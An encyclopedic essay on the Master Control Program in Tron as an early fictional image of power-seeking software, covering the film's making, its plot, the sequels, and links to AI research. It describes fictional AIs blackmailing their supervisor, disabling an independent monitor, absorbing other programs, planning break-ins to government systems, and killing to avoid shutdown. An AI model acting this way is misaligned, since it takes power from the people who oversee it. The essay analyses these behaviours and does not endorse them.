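# The Master Control Program in Tron as an early image of power-seeking software

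## The 1982 film and the computers of its time

The Master Control Program, or MCP, is the villain of *Tron*, a science fiction film that Walt Disney Productions released on July 9, 1982. In the story, this software runs the mainframe, or large central computer, of a technology company called ENCOM. It goes beyond that job by absorbing other programs, blackmailing the executive who installed it and planning to take over the computers of the Pentagon and the Kremlin. AI researchers now call this kind of behavior power-seeking.

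Power-seeking is behaviour by which a system gains or keeps resources, access or influence beyond what its task requires. A program that schedules a factory's deliveries has to read the order book, but it is seeking power if it also collects the administrators' passwords or prevents anyone from switching it off. Power may be only an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued because it helps to reach another, as when a person wants money only to buy a house. A program could seek control over other people's computers for the same reason.

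The film's hero, Kevin Flynn (Jeff Bridges), is a programmer who used to work at ENCOM and now runs a video arcade. Ed Dillinger (David Warner), a former colleague, passed off Flynn's games as his own and rose to senior executive vice president because of them. Flynn keeps breaking into the company's computer to look for proof. Alan Bradley (Bruce Boxleitner), who still works at ENCOM, has lost access to his own project, a security program called Tron that would monitor the MCP. Bradley and the engineer Lora Baines get Flynn into the building at night, where the MCP uses an experimental laser to convert him into data. He wakes inside the mainframe, where programs appear as people and each looks like the human who wrote it. Boxleitner therefore also plays Tron, while Warner plays Dillinger's counterpart Sark and voices the MCP. The programs call humans Users and talk about them roughly as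 believers talk about gods. Flynn and Tron eventually destroy the MCP.

### Who wrote the villain

Steven Lisberger, who directed the film, was a young animator in Boston when he first saw video games. He liked them partly because they offered a way into computing, which otherwise shut people out. He complained to Patterson (1982), in *The Making of Tron*, that computing was like photography, where technical talk soon produces a clique and everybody else feels left out. According to Patterson, he and the producer Donald Kushner already had a treatment for the film when they moved to the west coast in 1977. Other magazines of the time dated the idea differently. Solomon, in *The Secrets of TRON*, wrote that the two had been planning the film since 1976, and Christie, in *TRON*, put the start in 1978.

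Lisberger's studio knew a good deal about animation but almost nothing about computers. Bonnie MacBird, who had spent four years as a development executive at Universal, joined to research and write the script. She worked on it for two years, according to *Bonnie MacBird*, a profile by the Los Angeles chapter of the computer graphics society SIGGRAPH, and produced early test shoots. The technical adviser was Alan Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Accounts differ on how he joined. According to *“Tron” The first full-scale CG movie in history*, on the Japanese film site CINEMORE, MacBird proposed him to Lisberger. In another version, Kay read about the film in *Variety* and got in touch himself.

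CINEMORE also credits Kay with several of the story's central ideas, including programs with human personalities and a master program that defies its users and controls the space inside the computer. If that is right, the idea for the film's villain came from a professional designer of computer systems. But CINEMORE was writing more than thirty years later, and Lisberger gives a different account. On Strickland's podcast episode *Tron* (2017), the host asked him what had inspired the MCP, hinting at three-letter organisations. Lisberger instead talked about *The Wizard of Oz*, whose wizard is an impressive face with very little behind it, and about "that little chess player", apparently the chess program from which the MCP grows in the story. The MCP's face came from a computer-animated juggler in a top hat that he had seen at Triple-I, one of the companies that made the film's graphics.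 He also thought of the character as a kind of food processor that takes programs in and extracts their information.

The two accounts are largely compatible, since Lisberger was mostly describing how the MCP looks and Kay may well have supplied what it does. Still, no one person can safely be given sole credit for the character, and the later history of the script makes credit even harder to assign.

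Lisberger and Kushner put about $300,000 into developing the film and failed to raise the rest privately, so they took it to Disney in 1980. Disney paid for a test reel, liked it and agreed to finance the picture. Patterson reports that the script was then rewritten again with input from the studio. MacBird had imagined Flynn as a comic part and suggested Robin Williams for it. The new versions were more serious, with less science and a quasi-religious element in which programs have faith in Users and a tyrant makes them renounce it. None of MacBird's dialogue survived, and she later spoke of a bitter dispute over credits. In a 2002 essay for the film channel TCM, Emily Soares counted 36 outlines and 18 rewrites.

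One of those versions is a fourth draft by Charlie Haas, dated April 6, 1981, and "based on the screenplay by Steven Lisberger and Bonnie MacBird". *TRON* (Haas, 1981) opens on a dark screen where lines of code draw a muscular figure. A voice explains that people are designing artificial intelligence programs to help in every area of life, then wonders whether these programs are only electrical impulses or a new form of life. Artificial intelligence was therefore an explicit subject of the script fifteen months before the film's release, and Haas introduced it as something meant to help people. The finished film credits the screenplay to Lisberger alone and the story to Lisberger and MacBird, although TCM lists Haas as a co-writer.

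### The mainframe and the personal computer

Much of the plot depends on ENCOM's computer being a mainframe, which a present-day viewer can easily miss. Many people share a mainframe, each working at a terminal that is little more than a screen and a keyboard. The files and processing are all on the mainframe, and whoever administers it decides who may log in and which files they may open. When Bradley loses his access, he can't continue working on Tron at home, because his work exists only on the company's computer.

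Most serious computing still worked this way when MacBird started writing. In 1979, according to CINEMORE, banks and corporate laboratories had IBM mainframes, universities had refrigerator-sized "minicomputers", and a few small machines such as the Apple II and the Commodore PET pleased hobbyists but disappointed anyone who tried to do office work on them. In The Machine that Changed the World's *Alan Kay interviewed for the TV series* (1990), Kay recalled that some people in the early days thought computers would never shrink, and calculated how many Empire State Buildings full of vacuum tubes future computers would require.

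Kay took the other side of that argument. At PARC he had conceived the Dynabook, a computer simple enough for a child, and his group had built the Alto, an early personal computer, as an interim step towards it. The first Alto was running in 1973, but Xerox was slow to sell anything like it. MacBird visited PARC in 1979, the same year as Steve Jobs of Apple. Afterwards she sent Kay draft pages over a telephone line, and he revised them on the Alto's word processor. The story of a mainframe that locks out its users was therefore developed partly on a machine whose designers wanted every user to have their own computer. Bradley is modelled on Kay, and his office on the places where Kay had worked.

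The film can partly be read as propaganda for the personal computer, but its target was who controlled large shared computers and what they used them for. Asked in the Los Angeles Times interview *‘Tron: Legacy’ director* (2010) whether the MCP would return in the sequel, Lisberger said it was "the old technology of the mainframe" and more or less obsolete. But his team could not have made the film without such machines. One of the graphics companies calculated its images on a Perkin-Elmer mainframe with two megabytes of memory, and Disney kept track of the production schedule on a Univac.

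Lisberger also worried about records. *Exploring the "TRON" Phenomenon*, a feature that the Disney Channel's magazine ran for the film's television premiere in April 1983, quotes him on his "disturbing notion" that pieces of everyone now existed inside computers. Every bank card transaction, tax return, driver's licence and magazine subscription added a little more. He made no distinction between records held by the state and those held by companies. He said this notion was the concept behind the film. It explains why programs have the faces of the people who wrote them, since the figure inside the machine represents the data it holds about a person. It also makes the MCP's seizure of other people's programs more uncomfortable than plain theft, because each program is, in the film's terms, somebody's double.

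In 2017, Lisberger told Strickland that the fear had been real but misdirected. Everybody expected computers to take personal data by force and use it against its owners, he said, and none of the experts who gave him notes on the story foresaw that people would be eager to hand it over.

### A reassuring film with a frightening computer

Given all this, it is surprising that Lisberger said he hoped to reduce some people's fear of technology by linking computers to video games. In *Disney Empire Strikes Back*, a feature in the computing weekly *InfoWorld* just before the release, he told Wise that he worried about a widening gap between people who understood computers and people who did not. He said everyone had access to the world inside the computer, provided they could say that "we are not terrified of technology" and learn from it instead.

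Lisberger's intended audience was nervous about computers. In "Tron", a 1982 preview of the film for the magazine *Interface Age*, Cavuoto remarked that computers were taking over more and more functions from human operators in factories, in markets and on the battlefield, and that it was becoming hard to tell where human supervision stopped. Lisberger remembered people older than himself, including those at Disney, as terrified of computers. It seems perverse to try to calm such people with a story about a computer that kidnaps a man and plans to break into the Pentagon.

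The film has computer programs on both sides of its conflict, since Tron and most of the other sympathetic characters are programs too. The ENCOM system goes wrong because one program, the MCP, has all the access and has cut the others off from the people they work for. The remedy is to open the system up again. Nobody in the story proposes to do without computers, and a viewer could fear the MCP and still want a personal computer such as the Apple II.

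Wise's plot summary gives another reason why the villain need not count against the technology. She wrote that inside the computer, the MCP "takes on the (evil) nature of the executive". On this reading, the program is bad because Dillinger is, just as Tron is upright because Bradley is, which fits the rule that programs resemble their authors. A program that inherits a crook's character differs from a power-seeking one, which grabs control because control is useful for almost anything. The film only partly supports Wise's reading, since by the time the story begins, the MCP is giving Dillinger orders and he is frightened of it.

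Disney's own publicity did little to support the reassuring message Lisberger had given *InfoWorld*. The Disney Channel's magazine said nearly the opposite, describing Flynn's break-in as the start of a "battle between man and machine".

### The other MCP

There was a real Master Control Program. In 1961 the Burroughs Corporation, an American computer maker, gave that name, abbreviated MCP, to the operating system of its B5000 mainframe. An operating system loads other programs, divides the memory among them and controls when each one uses the processor. The Burroughs MCP did this for several programs at a time, which was advanced for its day.

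The match with the film is so close that a borrowing seems likely, and Kay, who knew the B5000 well, is the most obvious source. In *A Visit With Alan Kay*, Atwood quotes a passage in which Kay traces some later ideas in programming languages back to that machine. CINEMORE credits Kay with the character and explains "MCP" as another name for an operating system, but it does not mention Burroughs. Neither did Lisberger when Strickland asked him where the MCP came from. A screenwriter could also have come up with "master control program" independently, so the link remains a reasonable guess, with no document or witness to confirm it.

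The name "Master Control Program" describes the job of an operating system, which needs power over other programs to do its work. That job is useful for the story because it gives the MCP legitimate control of ENCOM's mainframe from the start. The question of power-seeking concerns only the power it takes beyond that.

### How early is early?

The first stories about machines that seize control appeared well before *Tron*. By 1982, science fiction readers already knew at least three of them.

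In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. When two astronauts discuss disconnecting it after an apparent error, HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let the other back on board. HAL gains almost no control beyond what it already had. It kills to stay switched on, saying that the mission is too important for humans to put at risk.

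Colossus, the computer in D. F. Jones's 1966 novel and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), starts with far more power. The United States government gives it sole control of the country's nuclear missiles, believing that a machine will keep the peace more reliably than people. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, demands a link with it and launches missiles when the two governments cut the connection. The joined machines then take control of the world, reasoning that this is the surest way to prevent war.

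Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is the closest to *Tron*. A student writes a program to break into IBM mainframes and gives it two drives, one to acquire memory and the other to avoid detection. It spreads over telephone lines from one computer to the next and becomes intelligent along the way. P-1 has no body or building of its own, and it grows by occupying other people's machines. Christie's preview of *Tron* describes the MCP in similar terms, as having "a knack for patching into others' computers".

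Lisberger mentioned none of these to Strickland, so they are precedents rather than known sources. The MCP is early only in a limited sense, because a machine that resists being switched off, one that extorts obedience from governments and a program that spreads by taking over computers had all appeared by 1977. If Kay and MacBird did work out the MCP together, it was about two years after Ryan's book came out.

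*Tron* mainly changed the setting. HAL has a mission, Colossus has an arsenal and P-1 has instructions to grow, whereas the MCP is office software that began as a chess program. No government gave it weapons, and the man who should supervise it is hiding a theft.

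## How the Master Control Program gains, keeps and loses power

By the time *Tron* opens, the MCP already runs most of ENCOM, and the characters mention its rise only in passing. Dumont, an elderly program who guards the tower where programs talk to their Users, tells Sark that he is old enough to remember the MCP when it was just a chess program.

### From chess program to corporate raider

Accounts differ on who wrote that chess program. According to the fan-written Tron Wiki, Dillinger did. In other accounts, Walter Gibbs (Barnard Hughes), the scientist who founded ENCOM in his garage, wrote it, and Dillinger took it over and improved it. BreezeWiki's *Ed Dillinger*, an entry in a fan encyclopedia, is compatible with either version. It credits Dillinger with writing the MCP in or before 1979, but also with converting it from a chess program whose author it doesn't name.

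The dialogue mostly suggests that Dillinger wrote the MCP. In their quarrel, transcribed on the fan-edited site TV Tropes (*Quotes / A.I. Is a Crapshoot*), he protests, "I wrote you!" and the MCP answers, "I've gotten 2,415 times smarter since then." Dillinger is unreliable on authorship, since he built his career by putting his name on another man's games. But here he is talking in private to the program itself, which has no reason to flatter him and doesn't contradict him. The casting also supports his claim, because programs in the film resemble the people who write them. The MCP has the voice of David Warner, who plays Dillinger, whereas Gibbs's double is Dumont.

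A remark by Alan Bradley, which IMDb quotes, is harder to reconcile with this account. He complains that the system has had "more bugs than a bait store" ever since Dillinger "got that Master Control Program", as if Dillinger had acquired it somewhere. Bradley may just not know where it came from. Or perhaps Gibbs wrote a chess game and Dillinger wrote everything that made it dangerous, in which case the quarrel would still make sense.

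Dillinger decided what to use the MCP for, whoever wrote the original. According to BreezeWiki, he built it to appropriate any program that looked useful, including Flynn's game *Space Paranoids*. Both Dillinger and the MCP benefited, because the stolen games made him an executive with enough authority to leave it in charge of the company's mainframe.

By 1982 the Master Control Program is also raiding other organisations, including government offices. Two of the prisoners Flynn meets inside the computer are programs taken from other organisations. Ram is an actuarial program who used to work for an insurance company. Crom, who calculates compound interest at a savings and loan, tells a guard that there has been a mistake, that he can't play video games and that his User, a branch manager called Mr. Henderson, will be angry. The guard dismisses him as "another religious nut", according to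 the quotation pages of Movie Mistakes.

The MCP absorbs the captured programs it can use, adding their abilities to its own. The others must either renounce the Users and join the MCP's forces, or fight in Sark's gladiatorial games until they lose and die. This persecution has a practical purpose, because a program that believes in its User will also take that User's orders. Humans can no longer direct the programs that give up the belief, and the games kill those that refuse.

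Dillinger made the raids possible by building a tool for taking other people's software. ENCOM's managers then did not monitor the tool's connections to the outside world, a problem Bradley is trying to fix when the story begins.

### The lockout

The MCP's first crisis begins when Flynn sends a program called Clu into the mainframe to find the file that would prove he created the games. The MCP catches Clu and demands the name of his User. When Clu refuses to talk, the MCP "derezzes" him, the film's word for deleting a program. It then calls Dillinger back early from a trade show. The two are still on easy terms, and Dillinger addresses the MCP as "Master C".

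Dillinger authorises the MCP to cut off everyone in Group-7, Flynn's old security group. There is a real intruder, and an honest administrator might well have done the same. But the order also shuts out current employees who have done nothing wrong, including Bradley, and leaves fewer people able to see what the MCP is doing. An executive with the proper authority has granted the order for a plausible reason, so the MCP hasn't had to deceive anyone or break any rule.

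Dillinger also has a private reason to keep Flynn out, since he will lose his position if Flynn finds the file that proves the theft. The MCP can blackmail Dillinger only while the theft is secret, so it shares his interest in stopping Flynn, even though it will shortly use the theft against him.

Gibbs, the company's founder, also objects to the restrictions. He insists that computers exist to serve their users' requests, and Dillinger replies that they exist to do the company's business. When Gibbs persists, Dillinger threatens to dismiss him. Gibbs fails to restore his colleagues' access, and the MCP doesn't have to intervene.

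### What Tron would do

Bradley goes to Dillinger to complain and describes Tron, the program he has been working on. Tron monitors all contacts between ENCOM's system and other systems, and shuts down anything that nobody has scheduled. Dillinger asks whether it is part of the Master Control Program. Bradley says that it will run independently and adds, "It can watchdog the MCP as well." He also mentions a memo he sent Dillinger about it, which Dillinger has apparently not read or has forgotten.

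Each part of this description threatens the MCP. Its raids all pass through the connections that Tron would inspect, and none of them is on any schedule that Bradley could have seen. Tron would therefore stop them routinely, without having to work out what the MCP was planning. Because Tron would run independently, the MCP could not decide what it reported or switch it off, as it could with one of its own components.

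Dillinger's lockout was aimed at Flynn, but it had already stalled Tron too, seemingly by accident. Once the MCP learns what Bradley is building, it wants Tron stalled permanently. It tells Dillinger that it can't risk having anyone independent monitor it, because it has entered so many outside systems.

Bradley designed Tron to run separately from the MCP, which could prevent the MCP from editing Tron's reports. But Tron still has to run on the mainframe the MCP controls, so the MCP can seize it. When Flynn arrives inside the computer, Tron is already a prisoner in the games.

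### The Pentagon, the Kremlin and the stolen games

In the same conversation, the MCP mentions that it was going to break into the Pentagon the following week and expects this to be no harder than General Motors was. Dillinger's alarm suggests that he knew about the corporate raids but not about this plan. When he asks what it wants with the Pentagon, the MCP says it wants the same thing from the Kremlin. It says it is "bored with corporations" and that, with the information it can reach, it can run things "900 to 1200 times better than any human".

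The MCP claims to be 2,415 times smarter than when Dillinger wrote it and up to 1,200 times better than a person at running things, but it doesn't explain what these comically exact numbers measure. Nobody in the film sees evidence for either claim. Bradley, the only employee who comments on its performance, complains that the system has more bugs than a bait store. The MCP has shown that it can get into other people's systems, which is a different skill from governing a country.

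When Dillinger tries to reassert his authority, the MCP threatens to give the press evidence that he stole Flynn's games, and he gives in. Without gaining any new technical power, the MCP now has a senior executive who will keep Tron out of the system and continue defending its restrictions to the staff. The threat works because Dillinger stole the games, hid the theft, and would rather protect his job than confess.

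Dillinger could test whether the MCP would carry out its threat to expose him. Exposure would ruin him, but it would also remove the MCP's protector and vindicate Flynn, who has been breaking into its files. Dillinger never takes that risk, and he never tries to have the machine switched off. He is the most powerful human at ENCOM and is supposed to supervise the MCP, but he works for it because he fears for his reputation.

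### The laser

Bradley and Lora Baines (Cindy Morgan) bring Flynn into the building that night so he can forge a higher access code, which would let him look for his evidence and let Bradley finish Tron. Flynn sits at the terminal in Baines's laboratory, in the path of the experimental laser she and Gibbs have built, which they tested on an orange earlier that day. The MCP can operate the laser and uses it on Flynn.

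The people whose decisions lead to this step mean no harm. Two scientists let the mainframe control an experimental laser, and two friends put Flynn in front of it. Until then, the MCP could affect people only through their files, access rights and secrets. The laser lets it physically remove a person from the outside world.

Bringing Flynn into the computer is also the MCP's worst mistake. In *Paranoid Machines*, an essay in an online arts journal, Brown (1999) asked why the MCP doesn't just kill Flynn, as HAL would have done. Just before firing the laser, the MCP tells Flynn, "I'd like to go up against you and see what you're made of." Later it prevents Sark from killing him. Brown suggested, half playfully, that the MCP may be bringing about its own destruction on purpose to escape the closed system it rules, as the artificial intelligences in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* use humans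 to escape their constraints.

The plot gives a simpler explanation. According to the Tron Wiki, the MCP tells Sark, "I want him in the games until he dies playing." It wants to beat Flynn before he dies, out of vanity and perhaps because it used to be a chess program. Brown's version would require the MCP to have planned its own defeat, but it spends the last part of the film trying hard to avoid defeat. He was right that a purely practical machine would have killed Flynn at the terminal.

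### How it falls

As a User, Flynn can alter the world inside the computer in ways that programs cannot. He rebuilds a wrecked patrol craft by touching it, and later holds a ship together while it dissolves around him. But he doesn't know how to destroy the MCP, and Bradley, who does, is outside the computer.

The decisive step is therefore a message from Bradley to Tron. Tron escapes from the games and reaches an input/output tower, one of the places where programs communicate with their Users. The MCP and Sark have been trying to control this communication, and most programs can't reach their Users at all. Dumont lets Tron through, and Bradley sends Tron the instructions he needs to attack the MCP. Because he helped Tron, Dumont ends up among the captives whom Sark ships to the MCP's core.

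There the MCP appears as a huge red face on a spinning cylinder, with a shield around it and the captured programs pinned to a wall in front. "You will each become a part of me," it tells them. Tron fights Sark outside and badly damages him. The MCP then transfers its functions to Sark, who grows to many times Tron's height, but Tron still turns his attack on the core. Flynn jumps into the MCP's beam to distract it. A gap opens in the shield, and Tron throws his disc through it and destroys the MCP.

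The effects are immediate because so much depended on one program. The lockouts end, the towers light up, and programs can speak to their Users again. The laser returns Flynn to the laboratory, where a printer produces the proof that Dillinger "annexed" his work. The next morning Dillinger finds the same evidence on his office screen. The file that the MCP used to control him is now public, and he has lost his power along with the MCP.

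Some of the losses are permanent, since Clu, Crom and Ram are dead. ENCOM doesn't change much. It still owns the mainframe, and the film ends with Flynn as the company's chief executive, arriving by helicopter as Dillinger did. Brown made fun of this reward in his plot summary. The viewer has good reason to trust Flynn more than Dillinger, but the film doesn't show him giving up any of the authority that Dillinger abused, or putting Tron on permanent watch.

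### Whose ambition is it?

The MCP gives several separate reasons for wanting power. It claims to be more competent than people, it is bored, and it despises the humans it has to work with. It never says what it would do with the Pentagon or the Kremlin, beyond running things better.

The MCP can be read as a machine with an ambition of its own. The best evidence is Dillinger's shock at the Pentagon plan. He didn't order it and stands to gain nothing from it, and the MCP has to blackmail him into going along. Its war on belief in the Users also fits this reading, since Dillinger is a User himself and has no obvious reason to want programs to stop obeying people. The film's TV Tropes page presents the MCP this way, as a despotic AI that grew smarter and more influential until it seized control of the computer world. Apple's catalogue entry likewise calls it "power-hungry". The passage Brown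 quoted from Disney's original press kit describes a vast computer system "controlled by a single program" and mentions no executive.

The MCP can also be read as a corporate villain's tool that outgrew its owner. This is closer to Wise's description in *InfoWorld*, in which the program takes on the executive's evil nature, and Patterson likewise called it "Dillinger's Master Control Program". The MCP began by stealing for Dillinger, and everything it does later is the same thing on a larger scale. It takes other people's programs, as he took Flynn's games, and silences anyone who might expose it. Dillinger shares its contempt for others, and in Brian Daley's novelisation, according to TV Tropes, he secretly despises Bradley for his earnest integrity. Gibbs links programs to their makers when he tells Dillinger that "our spirit remains in every program" that people design.

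Some early coverage didn't distinguish between the two villains. In a 1982 preview for the Australian magazine *Cinema Papers*, Salkin and Stone wrote that "a single malevolent program" controls the world inside the computer, and in the next sentence called "the evil Dillinger" its overlord. The confusion is understandable, since Warner played several roles.

The finished film drops the narrator of Haas's 1981 draft, who wondered whether programs were a new form of life. It shows programs with fears and loyalties from the start, and most of them want only to go back to work for their Users. Programs in *Tron* don't seek power just because they have minds, so something else must explain why the MCP does.

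When the MCP complains during the quarrel about the risk of being monitored, Dillinger says that it is his own fault because he programmed it to want too much. The line supports the reading in which the MCP is Dillinger's instrument, as an explanation of where its ambition came from. But Dillinger didn't devise the Pentagon plan, which he hears about only a moment later. He wanted a program that would keep acquiring things for him, but he seems to have made it want more without limiting what it could take or giving it a lasting reason to take things for him.

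## The Master Control Program in sequels, games and talk about AI

On October 6, 1982, within three months of the film's release, Mattel Electronics published *Tron: Maze-A-Tron*, a game for its Intellivision console in which players fight the MCP. As Flynn, the player first crosses a maze of computer circuits, collecting energy while the film's patrol craft chase him. He then faces the MCP and has to throw his disc at pairs of bits that match the numbers in the corners of the screen, while the MCP fires lasers from its eyes. A 25-page manual introduced terms such as "bus" and "stack", so players picked up a little about computers, as Lisberger had hoped his audience would.

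A stand-alone electronic game stayed closer to the film's ending. Worley's January 1983 magazine review, *Destroy the MCP in Tron!*, described three contests in a row: a race on light cycles, which leave walls behind them, a disc-throwing duel with Sark, and an attack on the MCP. In the attack, the player, as Tron, makes a hole in the barrier around the MCP with one disc, then has to throw another through the moving gap. If the second disc misses, the barrier repairs itself. Worley advised timing the throw by a shadow that falls across the MCP's face.

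Both games leave out Dillinger, the lockout and the blackmail, so the MCP is mainly a large face at the end of the last level. In Mattel's version, the MCP wants to control the whole human race, which is more than it ever says in the film. In both games, defeating it sends the player back to the first stage at a higher difficulty, so nobody can beat it for good. Worley called the contests "man against machine", much as the Disney Channel's magazine described the film, although the hero on the screen, Tron, is a program himself.

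### New villains in the sequels

The first full-length sequel was another game, *Tron 2.0* (2003), a first-person shooter by Monolith Productions whose hero is Alan Bradley's son, Jet. The company FCon (Future Control Industries) has taken over ENCOM and kidnapped Alan. It plans to turn human hackers into data and send them through the world's networks as spies. People are now raiding other organisations' computers, as the MCP did, and the game hints that FCon's chief executive may be Dillinger. The main artificial intelligence in the story, Ma3a, is on Jet's side.

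*Tron 2.0* also makes Alan's own work dangerous. He has written an update of Tron, called Tron Legacy, to protect Ma3a. Jet finds the source code and turns it into a running program, then learns that its only function is to kill rogue Users inside the computer, whereas the original Tron only policed the mainframe's outside connections. Jet is a User, so he has to flee.

The comic *Tron: The Ghost in the Machine*, which followed the game, first appeared in 2006. A damaged digital copy of Jet splits into three, and one passes himself off as the MCP while other programs organise a resistance. The original MCP has no part in this conflict, but its name is a useful disguise for someone who wants to rule a computer, at least among characters and readers who remember the original.

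Disney disregarded the events of *Tron 2.0* when it made the film *Tron: Legacy* (2010). The Los Angeles Times transcribed a question-and-answer session at a screening of the trailer early that year. Asked whether the MCP would return, the director, Joseph Kosinski, answered, "The MCP was destroyed." Lisberger then made his remark about the obsolete mainframe, and Kosinski added that they were "on a new server now". He described the new villain, Clu, as "kind of the next level of artificial intelligence".

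This Clu shares a name with the program that the MCP deletes in the first film. Flynn makes him in 1988 as a copy of himself, to help build a new computer world on a private server under his arcade, and tells him to create a perfect system. Then the ISOs, a new kind of program that nobody wrote, appear there. Flynn is delighted, but Clu regards them as flaws. In 1989 he seizes power, exterminates all but one of the ISOs and traps Flynn inside. Twenty years later he is preparing to lead an army into the physical world.

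Clu has a clearer reason for wanting power than the MCP, which never says what it would do with the Pentagon. He is trying to carry out an instruction, and anyone who might object to his idea of perfection is an obstacle. His author is also harder to blame, because Clu is a copy of the hero, while the MCP, as Wise could explain it in 1982, was a program that had taken on a crooked executive's nature.

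In *Legacy*, Flynn also brings in Tron to guard the new system, a precaution he doesn't take at the end of the first film. But Clu defeats Tron and reprograms him as an enforcer called Rinzler, which is worse than what the MCP did when it locked him up and made him fight. One trace of the MCP remains in the background, in a nightclub called End of Line after the phrase the MCP uses to end conversations.

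Disney's *Tron: Ares*, released in October 2025, reuses the title "Master Control Program" for its hero. Julian Dillinger, Ed's grandson, runs a rival company, Dillinger Systems. He creates Ares to be the perfect soldier and the Master Control Program of the company's computer world. Julian sends him after code that would let digital beings live permanently in the physical world, but Ares turns against him and sides with Eve Kim, the head of ENCOM.

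Most of the danger then comes from Ares's deputy, Athena, who keeps carrying out Julian's orders and takes them so far that she kills his mother. In the 1982 film, the viewer sees how far out of control the MCP is when it defies a Dillinger. In *Ares*, "Master Control Program" has become a job title, and the audience is meant to approve when its holder defies another Dillinger, because the film judges him by whom he disobeys and why.

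### Comparisons with real software

Most mentions of the MCP appear in plot summaries or discussions of the films. A writer who compares it with something real, however, must think the character explains that thing.

Brigadier Computers' *Introducing ChatGPT and its differences from the Master Control Program*, an undated web page, compares the MCP with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The writer asked ChatGPT whether it thought it was as smart as the MCP. ChatGPT replied that it had no thoughts or feelings. It described the MCP as a fictional AI designed "to control and manipulate computer systems" and said that their different programming and capabilities made a direct comparison difficult. The question was about intelligence, so the MCP serves as a famous example of a clever computer. The reply mentions control but leaves out the blackmail and planned break-ins that make the character an image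 of power-seeking.

Other uses of the MCP stay within fiction, such as Brown's comparison of it with HAL. TV Tropes lists the MCP's quarrel with Dillinger under "A.I. Is a Crapshoot", the site's name for stories in which an AI turns on its makers. That comes close to treating the MCP as a standard example of software that grabs control. But TV Tropes contributors try to collect every example, so an entry there is little evidence of how many people would recognise the reference.

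In writing about AI, MCP also stands for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. The AI company Anthropic published it in November 2024. Developers had been building a separate connection for every new source of data. With the protocol, they can make data such as a company's files available through a server, and AI applications that follow the protocol can connect to it. Anthropic also released ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) names David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers as the protocol's creators and doesn't mention *Tron*.

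The shared initials alone are no evidence of a link between the Model Context Protocol and the film's MCP. Burroughs had already used them for an operating system in 1961, and "model", "context" and "protocol" are all ordinary words in computing. Both the program and the protocol connect to other organisations' computers, but the program breaks into systems whose owners don't want it there, while the protocol works through servers that somebody has deliberately set up.

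The shared abbreviation probably makes the character harder to use as shorthand. Many readers who see "MCP" in an article about AI agents will think of the Model Context Protocol. A writer who means the villain has to give the full name and perhaps explain the film, so it might be quicker to mention Skynet instead.

### Skynet, HAL and Colossus

Skynet, the military computer system in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), becomes sentient and starts a nuclear war when people try to switch it off. CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026), an essay by Keith Roysdon, reports that many people on social media compared AI to Skynet that year. The essay is mainly about Colossus, the computer in the film that the headline calls forgotten. Colossus takes over the world, which the MCP only hopes to do, yet Roysdon still had to introduce it to his readers in December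 2026. He also joked that Ultron, the rogue AI of a 2015 *Avengers* film, must have learned everything from Colossus, or perhaps from HAL.

In *Forget Skynet*, Rojas (2026) proposed HAL as a better warning than Skynet, arguing that an AI that fails to understand people may be more dangerous than one that turns against them. An undated National Geographic article credits HAL with planting the idea that machines might one day become too intelligent for people to control. If that is right, HAL did so fourteen years before *Tron* came out.

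The Associated Press published a selection of films about AI in July 2026. *8 Hollywood films where AI is front and centre* (2026), the version in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, covers *The Terminator*, *2001*, *WALL-E*, *Blade Runner*, *Simone*, *Her*, *Interstellar* and *Ex Machina*. It omits *Tron*, which came out the same summer as *Blade Runner*. ABC News' longer version, *AI might be watching you* (2026), also includes *WarGames* (1983) and the animated comedy *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021).

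*WarGames*, released a year after *Tron*, also has a young hero who is good with computers and breaks into one that he shouldn't. He reaches the computer of the North American air defence command and nearly starts a world war, because the machine can't distinguish a game from a real attack. According to ABC News, President Reagan watched the film in the week it came out and asked military leaders how realistic it was. They decided that it was not far-fetched, and the government introduced early security measures for its computers. *Tron* had already shown a program planning to break into the Pentagon, but the plan goes no further than a conversation in Dillinger's office.

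*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) includes *Tron* among the 824 works it uses to test whether AI models would make better decisions than the machines in science fiction. The researchers had a language model name works in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, recall the important moments and write questions about them. The list also includes *Tron: Legacy*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *The Adolescence of P-1*.

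The bar for inclusion was low, though, as the model listed titles from memory, repeated some films and included unlikely ones such as *The Campaign*, a 2012 comedy about an election. To illustrate their method, Sermanet and colleagues chose WALL-E, Skynet, HAL and the paperclip maximizer. The last, which they took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, is a thought experiment about an AI that could turn everything, including people, into paperclips.

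These selections are good evidence that Skynet and HAL are better known than the MCP as warnings about AI. They show little about how often people mention the MCP, since an editor choosing eight films will leave out many that readers still talk about. A programmer who saw *Tron* as a child might compare overbearing office software to the MCP every week without any journalist or researcher recording it.

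The film-makers' own comments may explain part of the difference. Cameron still presents his film as a warning about real AI. "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen," he said, in a remark the Associated Press quoted in its list. Lisberger had dismissed his own villain as old technology. Skynet also kills most of humanity, which is easier to remember than the Master Control Program's plan to break into government computers.

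The later *Tron* films have done little to remind audiences of the MCP. *Tron* took about $50 million worldwide and *Legacy* about $410 million, so even allowing for higher ticket prices, far more people saw Clu in cinemas than saw the MCP.

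## How well the character matches power-seeking in AI research

One of the best-known arguments that AI systems would seek power also starts from a chess program. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, presented it as "The Basic AI Drives" at a workshop in Memphis in March 2008. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript he approved, Omohundro predicted that unless its designers were very careful, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

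Nothing in the talk suggests that he had *Tron* in mind. He brought up chess in response to another speaker, Ron Arkin, who had ended a talk on military robots by supposing that some of the audience would rather hear about chess machines.

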